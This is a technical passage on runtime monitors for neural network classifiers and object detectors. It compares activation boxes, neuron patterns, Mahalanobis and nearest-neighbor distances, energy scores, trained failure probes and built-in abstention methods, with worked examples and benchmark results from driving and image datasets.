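| Allowed distance $\gamma$ | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are real errors | Errors caught |
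|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | about 16% |

The researchers emphasize that at $\gamma = 2$ the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4% of images and that nearly a third of its alarms are real errors. But at that setting it misses five out of six errors. A stop-sign monitor for a classifier of German traffic signs did better. As $\gamma$ rose from 0 to 3, the share of images raising an alarm fell from 32.92% to 4.58%, and the share of alarms that were real errors rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. At $\gamma = 3$, the monitor still caught about three quarters of the errors it had caught at $\gamma = 0$.

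Cheng and his co-authors also argue that pattern monitors should be relatively easy to certify, because an alarm always means that the network has entered a state outside the stored set, whereas a statistical method can offer only a probability. Box monitors have the same property. However, safety engineers want to detect errors, and a network can be correct in a state outside the set. At $\gamma = 0$, every MNIST alarm correctly reported an unseen pattern, but the network still classified about nine in ten of those images correctly. The absence of an alarm does not guarantee a correct output either, because the model can be wrong while its activations are inside the set.

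The main practical weakness of the original design was its memory use. Cheng and his co-authors put the limit for decision diagrams at around 200 neurons. For stop signs, they monitored only a quarter of an 84-neuron layer, choosing the neurons with the most influence on the output. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling report that the program ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes when they tried to build a pattern monitor for an 84-neuron layer. A pattern monitor for a 40-neuron layer worked, but it took 17 seconds to check the 10,000 MNIST test images, compared with 2 seconds for boxes on four layers. It also took 48 seconds to build, compared with 8 seconds for boxes, though the 8 seconds excludes clustering time.

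Better use of hardware has since removed much of this limit. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a method that skips the diagram, stores the patterns as plain arrays on a graphics processor, and counts differing bits for many patterns in parallel. The method also extends patterns to convolutional layers. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of values instead of two. This keeps some of the information lost by recording only on or off, but a one-bit difference no longer has a clear physical meaning.

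### Learning from the model's mistakes

Both original monitors record only training images that the network classifies correctly. This matters especially for boxes, because one extreme example can set a minimum or maximum. Suppose a fifth truck image, which the network misclassified, had activations (3.0, 2.4). Including it would stretch the truck box to [1.0, 3.0] × [2.0, 3.2], and (2.0, 2.9) would no longer raise an alarm.

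Guérin and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out misclassified training images in their 54 test scenarios, using a box monitor without clustering. Average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at 0.68. The gain in recall was small compared with the variation between scenarios, but consistent enough to be clearly statistically significant. There was also a consistent loss of precision, too small to show in two decimal places. Any measurable effect is a little surprising, since one of the networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. The benefit may be smaller with clustering, because a stray image can end up in a small box of its own, but the step takes almost no extra work.

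Leaving the mistakes out also discards information about where the model goes wrong. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, keep that information in a second set of boxes. For each class, one set surrounds the activations of inputs that the network correctly assigned to the class, and the other surrounds those that it wrongly assigned to it. The monitor then has three possible verdicts:

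- It accepts the prediction if the new activations lie only in a box of correct cases.
- It returns "uncertain" if they lie in both kinds of box.
- It rejects the prediction in every other case.

Suppose the network wrongly labeled two training images as trucks, with activations (1.6, 3.0) and (2.2, 3.4). Their box is [1.6, 2.2] × [3.0, 3.4], which overlaps a corner of the original truck box. A new image at (1.7, 3.1) falls in the overlap, so the verdict is "uncertain", whereas the original monitor would have accepted the image.

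A large number of uncertain verdicts can mean that the boxes are too coarse, in which case smaller clusters will help. It can also mean that the network mixes right and wrong cases in the watched layer, which smaller boxes won't fix. To measure how coarse the boxes are, Wu and his co-authors divide the space into a grid of equal cells (the "resolution" in the title) and estimate what share of the cells the cluster boxes touch. In their small example with five data points, one box around everything covers all 25 cells, while two cluster boxes cover 7, or 28%. A low share means that clustering has removed a lot of empty space where a wrong answer could go undetected.

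The boxes of wrong cases are built from little data, because a well-trained network makes few mistakes on its training set. The MNIST network in these experiments had a training accuracy of 99.76%, which leaves about 144 mistakes among 60,000 images, or roughly 14 per class. A box drawn around so few examples will miss most of the region where errors can occur.

### Clusters, layers and false alarms

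Small clusters cause false alarms for a simple statistical reason. Take $n$ training values of one neuron and one new value from the same distribution. Each of the $n + 1$ values is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest, so the new one falls outside the recorded range with probability

$$\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

With 1,000 examples in a cluster, a normal input has about a 0.2% chance of falling outside a given neuron's range. But the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron is out of range, so if 84 neurons varied independently, about 15% of normal inputs would fall outside the box. With 100 examples in the cluster, about 81% would. The actual rates should be lower because neurons in a real layer are correlated and an input that misses one box may land in another. Even so, more neurons and fewer examples per cluster mean more false alarms.

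This fits the German traffic sign results in *Outside the Box*. Most classes in that dataset have fewer than 1,000 training images, and the boxes did not settle into a stable shape. The researchers had to use coarser clusters and enlarge every box by 10%.

Wu and colleagues studied the clustering parameter $\tau$ more systematically, building 480 monitors for the MNIST network, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve values of $\tau$. Half of the test images were digits and half were items of clothing. Among the monitors on the output layer, false alarms were rare at most settings, but misses were very common, which suggests that the boxes were usually too large. Lower values of $\tau$, which produce more clusters, caught more of the abnormal images, and false alarms began to increase only at very small values, mostly below 0.1. If $\tau$ is so small that each cluster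 contains one example, each box is a single point and the monitor would reject practically every new image. The effect of $\tau$ also differed between classes, with no effect for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, so Wu and colleagues recommend choosing it separately for each class and layer.

Clothing images are an easy test for a digit monitor, so these results probably overstate how well it works. The 2023 tutorial uses the same two datasets and cites its own choice as an example of unprincipled data collection.

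The best layer to monitor has to be found by experiment. Wu and his co-authors got the best results on MNIST from the output layer. For a classifier of clothing images, the fourth-to-last layer was better in most cases, and they know of no general rule for predicting which layer will work best. Requiring an input to pass the checks at several layers can add alarms but never remove any. In Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling's experiments on MNIST, most of the added alarms were correct. The extra layers helped most when the network had been trained on only a few of the ten digits, and the last hidden layer was enough when it had been trained on most of them.

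### Counting violations

The original box monitor gives the same verdict whether one neuron is slightly out of range or fifty are far out of range. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces this yes-or-no verdict with a score. One version counts the neurons that are out of range, and another adds up how far out they are. If a class has several boxes, the monitor uses the lowest score. In the truck example with a single box, (2.0, 2.9) has a count of 1 and a distance of 0.2, while (2.0, 3.5) has a count of 2 and a distance of 0.5. The operator can then set a threshold on the score.

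Counting the neurons that are out of range makes small clusters usable. By default, the method sets the number of clusters in each class to about the square root of the number of training images in that class. For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, that means about 70 clusters of about 70 images. By the formula above, each neuron would then be out of range on nearly 3% of normal inputs. With hundreds of neurons, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever any neuron was out of range would probably reject most new images, but a count can still distinguish an image with a few neurons out of range from one with a hundred.

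Three other changes extend the method to more networks and harder cases:

- In a convolutional layer, the same filter scans every position in the image, so the raw activations change when an object moves. The monitor summarizes each filter by its lowest response, its highest response, and the share of positions where the response is positive.
- The clusters come from those shares alone, while the boxes also use the other values. Clustering works poorly on very long lists of numbers, so this allows the monitor to watch more layers.
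- If the network is torn between classes, the monitor weights each class's score by the softmax probability. With probabilities of 0.6 for a truck and 0.4 for a car, and counts of 2 and 30, the combined score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.2.

Yahiaoui and his co-authors tested the scores on OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar images. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was given very different pictures, such as house numbers and textures, the distance score reached an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.907 for softmax confidence. On the large ImageNet-1K collection, the best box score for very different pictures was 0.951, slightly below the 0.965 of SCALE, a method that rescales activations. On transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many recent vision models, the scores beat every other method in the comparison at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble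 the training data.

The false-alarm rates are less encouraging. At the threshold that catches 95% of the very different pictures, the distance score rejected about 18% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and softmax confidence rejected about 32%. On ImageNet-1K, with unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, the box scores rejected about two thirds of ordinary images or more, and even SCALE rejected about 60%. No vehicle could operate with such rates. The tests also measured how well the scores detect unfamiliar images, not how well they detect the classifier's errors.

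In the new experiments, adding the last four convolutional layers to the layer just before the logits raised the AUROC for detecting very different pictures on CIFAR-10 from 0.925 to 0.955. For the hundred-category CIFAR-100 and unfamiliar images of a similar kind, adding those layers lowered the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.762. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which distinguish a house number from a frog but not one kind of animal from another. An engineer therefore needs to know which kind of unfamiliar image is the main danger before choosing the layers.

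### Object detectors

An object detector reports several objects per image, so one verdict on the whole image would be of limited use. *BAM* (2024) builds boxes from one list of activations per detected object and gives each object its own verdict. Schotschneider and colleagues report that it performed well on two driving datasets with very little extra computation. Dario and colleagues' monitor for the runway detector is similar, with boxes around the logits for each predicted rectangle. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies boxes to activations from the small layers added to a language model during fine-tuning, to filter out questions beyond the model's competence.

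When a monitor judges each object separately, false alarms add up quickly. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of familiar objects. If a street scene contains ten familiar objects and the false alarms are independent, it will wrongly reject at least one of them about 40% of the time.

A monitor of this kind also can't flag a pedestrian whom the detector has missed, because without a detection there are no activations to check. To find missed objects, a monitor has to read the layers that process the whole scene. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2024 monitor that does this for detectors using laser scans. It found missed objects better with earlier layers than with the last one.

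## How do distance scores and trained probes turn activations into an alarm?

A single box accepts any combination of values within its limits, including combinations that never occurred in training. Distance scores address this by measuring how far a new activation is from normal ones. Trained probes instead learn from labeled examples which activations tend to accompany mistakes.

### Distance from a class average

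The Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure from the 1930s, expresses how many standard deviations a point is from an average, with a correction for values that vary together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the activations of trained classifiers. They run the training images through the network, record the activations $z_i$ of the watched layer, and compute the mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$. They then pool the deviations from all classes into one shared covariance matrix,

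$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^\top,$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $y_i$ is the label of image $i$. The score of a new image with activations $z$ is its squared distance from the nearest class mean:

$$D^2 = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c).$$

Take the two neurons from the truck example again. Suppose a larger set of truck images gives a mean of (1.4, 2.6), standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3, and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. If a new point's values are $a$ and $b$ standard deviations from their means, the distance from the truck mean is given by

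$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

For the point (1.2, 3.1), $a$ is −1 and $b$ is about 1.67, so $D$ is about 6.0. For (1.6, 2.9), $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $D$ is about 1.0. Neither value of the first point is unusual by itself, which is why the single box accepted it. Its distance is large because one neuron is low while the other is high, although they normally rise and fall together in this class. If the activations followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions), fewer than one truck image in 50 million would be that far out. The point (1.4, 2.55), which the two small boxes rejected although it was probably normal, has a distance of only 0.4.

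Whether a distance of 6 is alarming depends on the layer. Over the training images, the average squared distance from an image's own class mean equals the number of neurons in the layer, so a typical distance in a layer of 84 neurons is about 9. The threshold therefore has to come from recorded scores.

Lee and colleagues chose this score because of a link between Gaussians and softmax. If each class's activations $z$ follow a Gaussian and all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, the term $z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$ is the same in every class's log density. It cancels when one subtracts the log densities of two classes, leaving a weighted sum of the activations for each class. The resulting class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The Mahalanobis distance keeps the cancelled term, which grows as $z$ moves away from the origin in any direction. A softmax classifier lacks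 this term, so it can be very confident about an activation far from all the training data.

The argument shows that Gaussian activations would lead to a softmax classifier, but it does not establish the converse. Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that a softmax classifier's activations are Gaussian: assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean is about as accurate as using the network's own output. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) found that the activations of each class failed a standard test of normality. With thousands of images per class, such a test can detect deviations too small to matter for a monitor. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) poses a more serious challenge, reporting that a version of the score with a single mean and no class information works almost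 as well. The score's success may therefore depend more on how the neurons vary together than on clusters around the class means.

Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures of house numbers. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, softmax confidence caught 32% of the house numbers and the basic Mahalanobis score caught 55%. Two additions raised the Mahalanobis result to 96%. The first shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance and recomputes the score, which requires a gradient and a second run of the network. The second combines scores from several layers, with weights fitted by logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. According to *Igeood* (2022), the data for fitting these weights include both familiar and unfamiliar images, so this version of the score needs more than normal data. *Igeood* also notes that the covariance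 matrix often has no inverse, in which case the monitor uses an approximation called a pseudo-inverse. The inverse doesn't exist, for example, when a neuron is zero on every training image.

A simpler Gaussian monitor fits a separate bell curve to each neuron. It needs no matrix, but it would accept (1.2, 3.1), because the two values are only 1.0 and 1.7 standard deviations from their means. A monitor from 2024 combines this idea with the boxes of Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling. Bell curves are less sensitive to outliers, since one extreme training image can move the side of a box a long way but has little effect on a mean and standard deviation computed from thousands of images. Several small boxes, in turn, can exclude combinations of values that separate bell curves allow. The combined monitor was tested on how well it detects wrong answers.

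### Distance from stored examples

Sun and colleagues avoid assuming any particular shape for the normal activations. They store the activations of every training image and measure how far a new one is from its neighbors. They first scale each list of activations to length one. If $z^*$ is the scaled activation of the new image and $z_{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbor among the stored ones, the score is

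$$r_k = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

For CIFAR-10, they chose $k = 50$ from ten candidates using validation data. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a few odd training images.

Among the original four trucks, without the scaling step, (1.2, 3.1) is 0.58 from its nearest neighbor and (1.4, 2.55) is 0.11 from its nearest neighbor. Nearest-neighbor distance would work just as well if normal activations formed a ring or a curved band, where the class mean can lie in a region with no normal activations.

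A drawback of the scaling is that it discards the overall size of the activations. An image at (10, 20) would have a distance of zero from the training truck at (1.0, 2.0), although its activations are ten times as large. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that nearest-neighbor distance performs poorly without the scaling.

The nearest-neighbor score also needs more memory than the Mahalanobis score. For a layer of 512 neurons and 50,000 training images, the monitor stores 25.6 million numbers. With ten classes, the Mahalanobis score needs only about 267,000, for the class means and the covariance matrix. Sun and colleagues note that modern search software can find approximate neighbors among billions of images within milliseconds. However, a small embedded computer may not have enough memory to hold the data.

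### Scores from the outputs alone

The simplest scores ignore the inner layers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum softmax probability, the softmax confidence described earlier, and raised an alarm when it was low. They tested it on errors and unfamiliar images. They found it misleading as a measure of confidence on its own, but it can still rank answers usefully, since a confidence of 94% is suspicious if correct answers usually get 99%.

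Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the information softmax discards. With logits $s_j$, and in its simplest form, the energy is

$$E = -\log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

Low energy counts as normal. The logits 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example have an energy of about −4.1, while −6, −9 and −10 have an energy of about 5.9, even though the softmax confidence is 94% in both cases. The logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. In an example with real images from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence was 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

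When 5% of ordinary images were rejected, energy missed an average of 33% of the unfamiliar images across six test sets, while softmax confidence missed 51%. Energy's advantage was much smaller over all thresholds, with an average AUROC of 0.919 compared with 0.909 for softmax confidence. Energy had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on images of textures and house numbers.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how likely an input is under the training distribution, because training lowers the energy of training images. The overall level of the logits does often carry information about familiarity, but the usual training loss does not guarantee it. Like softmax, the loss depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit would change the energy by 10 and leave the loss the same. *TriScore* (2026) addresses another problem. Some classes get larger logits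 than others even when the image gives no stronger evidence for them, so the method subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

Energy is also weak at detecting ordinary errors. Suppose the logits are 10, 10 and 0. The first two classes tie, so the softmax confidence is only 50%. But the energy is about −10.7, lower than for a confident answer with logits 4, 1 and 0. An energy-based monitor that accepts the confident answer would therefore accept the tied one too.

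### Learning from labeled failures

All the scores so far can work with normal data alone. They treat distance from normal operation as a sign of error, and nobody has to tell the monitor what an error looks like. A trained probe replaces this assumption with evidence about the model's actual mistakes. In its simplest form, a logistic probe, it estimates the probability of an error as

$$p(\text{error} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}},$$

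where $w$ holds one weight per neuron and $b$ is a constant. To train it, engineers run the unchanged model on labeled inputs and set $t_i = 1$ if the answer to input $i$ was wrong and $t_i = 0$ if it was right. They then choose $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \left[ t_i \log p_i + (1 - t_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right],$$

which penalizes the probe most when it is confident and mistaken.

Suppose the truck classifier tends to fail when the second neuron is high relative to the first, and training gives $w = (-6, 4)$ and $b = -4$. The probe then assigns an error probability of 77% to (1.2, 3.1) and 12% to (1.6, 2.9). It assigns less than one in a million to (3.0, 2.0), even though that point has a Mahalanobis distance of about 23 and so is unlike any truck in training. This is because the probe has learned only that errors occur in one direction, and (3.0, 2.0) lies far in the opposite direction.

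A distance score can flag a danger that nobody anticipated, but it misses errors that occur in normal-looking states. A probe can catch those errors, but only if its training data includes enough similar ones, and an accurate model makes few errors to train on.

### Missed objects and the choice of layer

Most of these scores extend easily to object detectors. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) applies several of them to the detections a detector keeps after its own filtering. Missed objects have no detection to score, so researchers on automated driving have trained monitors to find them by judging the whole scene. They often call this introspection, which *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* defines as continuous monitoring of a perception system to detect its erroneous decisions in operation.

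Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, built such a monitor for detectors that find objects in laser scans. They ran two trained detectors, PointPillars on the KITTI driving dataset and CenterPoint on NuScenes. They labeled a scan "Error" if the detector missed even one object, and counted an object as found only if a predicted box overlapped the true one by more than 70%. A second neural network then learned to predict this label from the detector's activations. The researchers trained it separately on different stages of the detector, with these results:

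| Activations the monitor reads | AUROC, KITTI | AUROC, NuScenes | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest stage (encoded laser points) | 0.842 | 0.920 | 11.5 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 2.0 ms |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 1.8 ms |
| All three combined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 2.0 ms |

The last layer was the worst choice on both datasets, although earlier monitors for camera images had mostly used it. Yatbaz and colleagues attribute this to the sparseness of laser data, since fewer than 1% of the activations are above zero. A distant pedestrian may return only a few laser points. If the detector loses these before the last layer, an early layer can still contain a trace of them. The early layers' higher resolution also explains why the earliest stage takes about six times as long to check.

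A newer monitor shows the same pattern but is much less accurate. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) summarizes each channel (the map of values that one filter produces) in the watched layers by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network takes these numbers as input for four consecutive scans covering 1.5 seconds. On NuScenes, two layers from the early and middle parts of CenterPoint gave an AUROC of 0.704. A later stage called the neck gave 0.637 alone, and adding it to the other two layers lowered the combined AUROC to 0.692. Using four scans instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704.

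The detector's own confidence did worse than chance here, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score among them.

The drop from 0.933 to 0.704, with the same type of detector and the same dataset, probably reflects the different labels as well as the simpler summaries. The 2024 monitor had to predict misses anywhere around the car, under a strict overlap rule. TRIM considers only road users in a corridor 50 meters long and 11 meters wide ahead of the car, and it accepts a prediction within 3 meters of the object's true center. Under the 2024 rule, almost any crowded scene will contain a miss, so a monitor can do well largely by recognizing crowded scenes. Consistent with this, AUROC in the TRIM experiments was higher when the matching rule was stricter. TRIM's narrower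 task is closer to what a driver would care about. On that task, its false-alarm rate was 24% when it caught half of the scans with a miss and 76% when it caught 95% of them. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a lightweight supplement to other evidence, not a standalone safety mechanism.

For image classifiers, as with the box scores, the best layer depends on what the monitor has to detect. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis scores from early layers often beat those from the last layer, for example on some sets of unfamiliar scenes and on one type of adversarial attack. Fitting a weight for each layer's score can reduce the influence of an unhelpful layer, but it requires examples of what the monitor should detect.

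### Comparing the detector with a second model

An alternative to searching for the right layer is to give the monitor another view of the image. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the internal features of a YOLOv8 object detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model that learned from images without labels. Both models stay unchanged. The researchers train only the part that compares them, in the following steps:

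1. The monitor takes YOLOv8's activations at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects, and merges them.
2. It combines the result with DINO's summary of the whole image, using attention, a mechanism that lets the network weight some parts of its input more than others.
3. Two small networks, called encoders, turn the combined detector features and the DINO summary into lists of 64 numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$.
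4. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert \, \lVert e_2 \rVert}.$$

Training uses images labeled "safe" if YOLOv8 found every person and "unsafe" if it missed at least one. Training pushes the two lists toward the same direction for safe images and toward opposite directions for unsafe ones. In operation, the monitor rejects any image that scores below 0.843.

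Using the angle is meant to make the monitor raise an alarm by default. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly at right angles, so their cosine is close to zero and would almost never reach 0.843. An image that confuses either model should therefore lead to a rejection. This assumes that the encoders produce roughly random output for strange images, but nothing in their design ensures that.

The researchers tested the monitor on 2,693 ordinary photographs containing 10,777 people. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people across all the photographs, and 84.5% of those in the photographs the monitor accepted at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The percentage rises because the monitor discards images in which YOLOv8 missed someone, not because YOLOv8 finds more people. Some of the gain probably comes from discarding crowded images, where a miss is more likely.

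The monitor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.929. Three scores built from normal data alone did little better than chance, and the best of them, nearest-neighbor distance, reached 0.543. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, because only their monitor learned from labeled failures. A fairer comparison is with a simple network trained on DINO's features and the same labels. In the images this network accepted, YOLOv8 had found 69.1% of the people. The full design with an ordinary classifier in place of the angle reached 83.7%, so the angle itself adds less than a percentage point. The reported comparisons don't include a monitor trained with the same labels on YOLOv8's features alone, so it is unclear how much DINO adds to an ordinary probe.

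The results are much weaker on unusual images such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 29.1% of the people across six sets of such images. It found 34.2% in the images the new monitor accepted and 32.8% when nearest-neighbor distance was used instead, though nearest-neighbor distance did better on sketches and handmade objects. The paper's results contradict its conclusion, which gives a figure of 85% for unfamiliar domains too. For images with rain, snow or fog, the new monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%.

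This pattern fits the assumptions behind the two approaches. On ordinary photographs, the detector's failures don't look unusual, so a score that measures unusualness is nearly useless and labels help a lot. On sketches, failures do tend to look unusual, so labels add less. In a second comparison, from TRIM, nearest-neighbor distance reached an AUROC of 0.617, while trained monitors reached about 0.7 on the same kind of summaries.

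Another weakness of the new method is that its failure labels came from photographs YOLOv8 had trained on. The detector may make fewer mistakes on those than on new images, and different kinds of mistakes. The monitor also has to run DINO on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues call the extra computation significant but did not measure the delay.

### How far the benchmarks agree

No method ranks first on every current benchmark, and the ranking can change from one set of test images to the next. Sun and colleagues compared four of the scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images each score missed at the threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary ones, so lower is better.

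| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.7 | 54.4 | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 45.2 | 10.2 | 67.7 | 18.5 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 54.6 | 27.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Textures | 66.5 | 55.2 | 23.2 | 26.7 |
| Places (Places365) | 62.5 | 42.8 | 83.5 | 47.8 |
| Average | 57.7 | 38.0 | 37.9 | 29.2 |

Nearest-neighbor distance has the best average, though it is not the best on any of the five sets. The Mahalanobis score is best on three and worst on the other two. An engineer who tested only on images of house numbers would choose the Mahalanobis score and then miss five out of six images of unfamiliar places. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise reports that several established methods are strongly biased toward particular datasets.

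Larger benchmarks disagree about which methods work best. Rescaling activations worked best on very different pictures in the ImageNet-1K tests described earlier, but *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark that takes its unfamiliar images from within the ImageNet-1K validation set, found methods that reshape activations or weights to be the weakest group among 21 detectors. A score from the Mahalanobis family was the best, or within 2.3 percentage points of the best, for every network tested. Even the best pairing of network and detector misclassified 64.4% of one group of images (familiar or unfamiliar) when the threshold was set to classify 95% of the other group correctly. By the same measure, one network averaged 21.2% on older test sets and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

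Some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the test images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also compared eleven older test sets with cleaned samples from them, and cleaning lowered the average error from 22.6% to 12.2%. The error fell by 25 points on one set and by less than one point on another. Such differences are larger than most of the gaps between competing methods.

If no score is best everywhere, a monitor can combine several. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this and reports better results than any existing post-hoc method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Like most of these comparisons, it measures how well a monitor recognizes unfamiliar images. Rankings based on a model's errors, like the one by Guérin and colleagues, are much rarer.

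## What is gained and lost by leaving the model unchanged?

Gray-box monitors work with a finished network. Engineers who control the training can instead train the network to return each answer with an estimate of whether to trust it. Ferreira and colleagues class such methods as internal mechanisms and independent monitors as external ones. Training can make a network keep information that it would otherwise discard and that a monitor added afterward couldn't restore. But retraining also changes the network's answers on ordinary inputs, and it requires data, computing power and access that the builder of a monitor may not have.

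### Building doubt into the model

Learning with rejection trains a classifier to answer some inputs and abstain on others. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes such a classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the average loss on those inputs. A post-hoc monitor leaves the classifier unchanged and can only choose where to abstain, whereas learning with rejection adjusts the classifier and the choice of where to abstain together, using a single loss function.

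One such method, DG, adds an output for abstaining to the usual $m$ categories. If $s_y$ is the softmax value of the correct category and $s_{m+1}$ that of abstaining, the loss on one training example is

$$-\log\left(s_y + \frac{1}{o}\, s_{m+1}\right),$$

where $o$ is a number above 1 that the engineer chooses. Suppose an image could equally well belong to any of three categories, and $o = 2$. Spreading the softmax evenly over the three gives a loss of $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Putting everything on abstaining gives $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so training pushes the network to abstain. If one category is 90% likely, answering gives the lower average loss. A larger $o$ makes abstaining less attractive.

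*SelectiveNet* (2019) describes a network whose shared layers feed three outputs, called heads. The prediction head classifies the input, the selection head gives a number $k$ between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept), and the auxiliary head is used only in training. With $\ell$ as the prediction head's loss on an example, $\phi$ as the average of $k$, and $c$ as the coverage the engineer wants, the network minimizes

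$$\alpha\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell k]}{\phi} + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \phi)^2\right) + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{aux}}].$$

Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4. Accepting all four gives an average loss of 0.5, while rejecting the last gives 0.2 at a coverage of 75%. The network could therefore lower its loss by rejecting nearly everything, so the squared term penalizes coverage below the target. The auxiliary head has to classify every example, so the shared layers still learn from the hard ones. The potential advantage over a post-hoc monitor is that the shared layers can specialize in the inputs the network accepts.

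Bayesian training starts from the fact that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. It estimates a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$ and averages the predictions $p_\theta$ of networks drawn from it. The uncertainty of the average prediction $\bar p$, measured by its entropy $H$, then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)] + I(Y; \theta).$$

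The last term measures how much the networks' predictions of the label $Y$ disagree. If two equally likely networks each give 99% to a different category, the average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network alone has an entropy of only 0.06, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement, which more training data could resolve. If both networks predict 50–50, the total entropy is the same but there is no disagreement, and the image is probably ambiguous.

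Ferreira and colleagues write that a safety monitor would in theory need only a clear understanding of the model's uncertainty. But calculating that uncertainty exactly is far too slow for a vehicle, and they judge the approximations either still too demanding to compute or too unreliable. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that even the exact calculation would not detect unfamiliar inputs. With enough training data, the distribution over weights shrinks to a point and the disagreement between models drawn from it disappears, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. They showed this with a Bayesian last layer that sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, approaching the performance of an ordinary layer.

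Outlier training shows the network examples of what it should not recognize. In the best-known version, outlier exposure, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x'), u)],$$

where $x$ is a familiar image with label $y$, $x'$ is an outlier, and $u$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of ten categories 10%. Low softmax confidence then serves as the alarm. An alternative is to add an output for "none of these". *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of methods for classifying plant diseases, calls this operationally demanding because someone has to know and label the unfamiliar images in advance.

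A network trained to recognize outliers can miss those that differ from its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "none of these" output trained on cups and skyscrapers. The extra output worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

If no suitable outliers exist, engineers can make synthetic ones. VOS, one of the methods that *BootOOD* (2025) reviews, generates them as artificial activations instead of images. *BootOOD* derives them from the activations of familiar images. Synthetic outliers remove the need to collect real ones, but they may be very different from them.

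### Cost, modularity and who can build it

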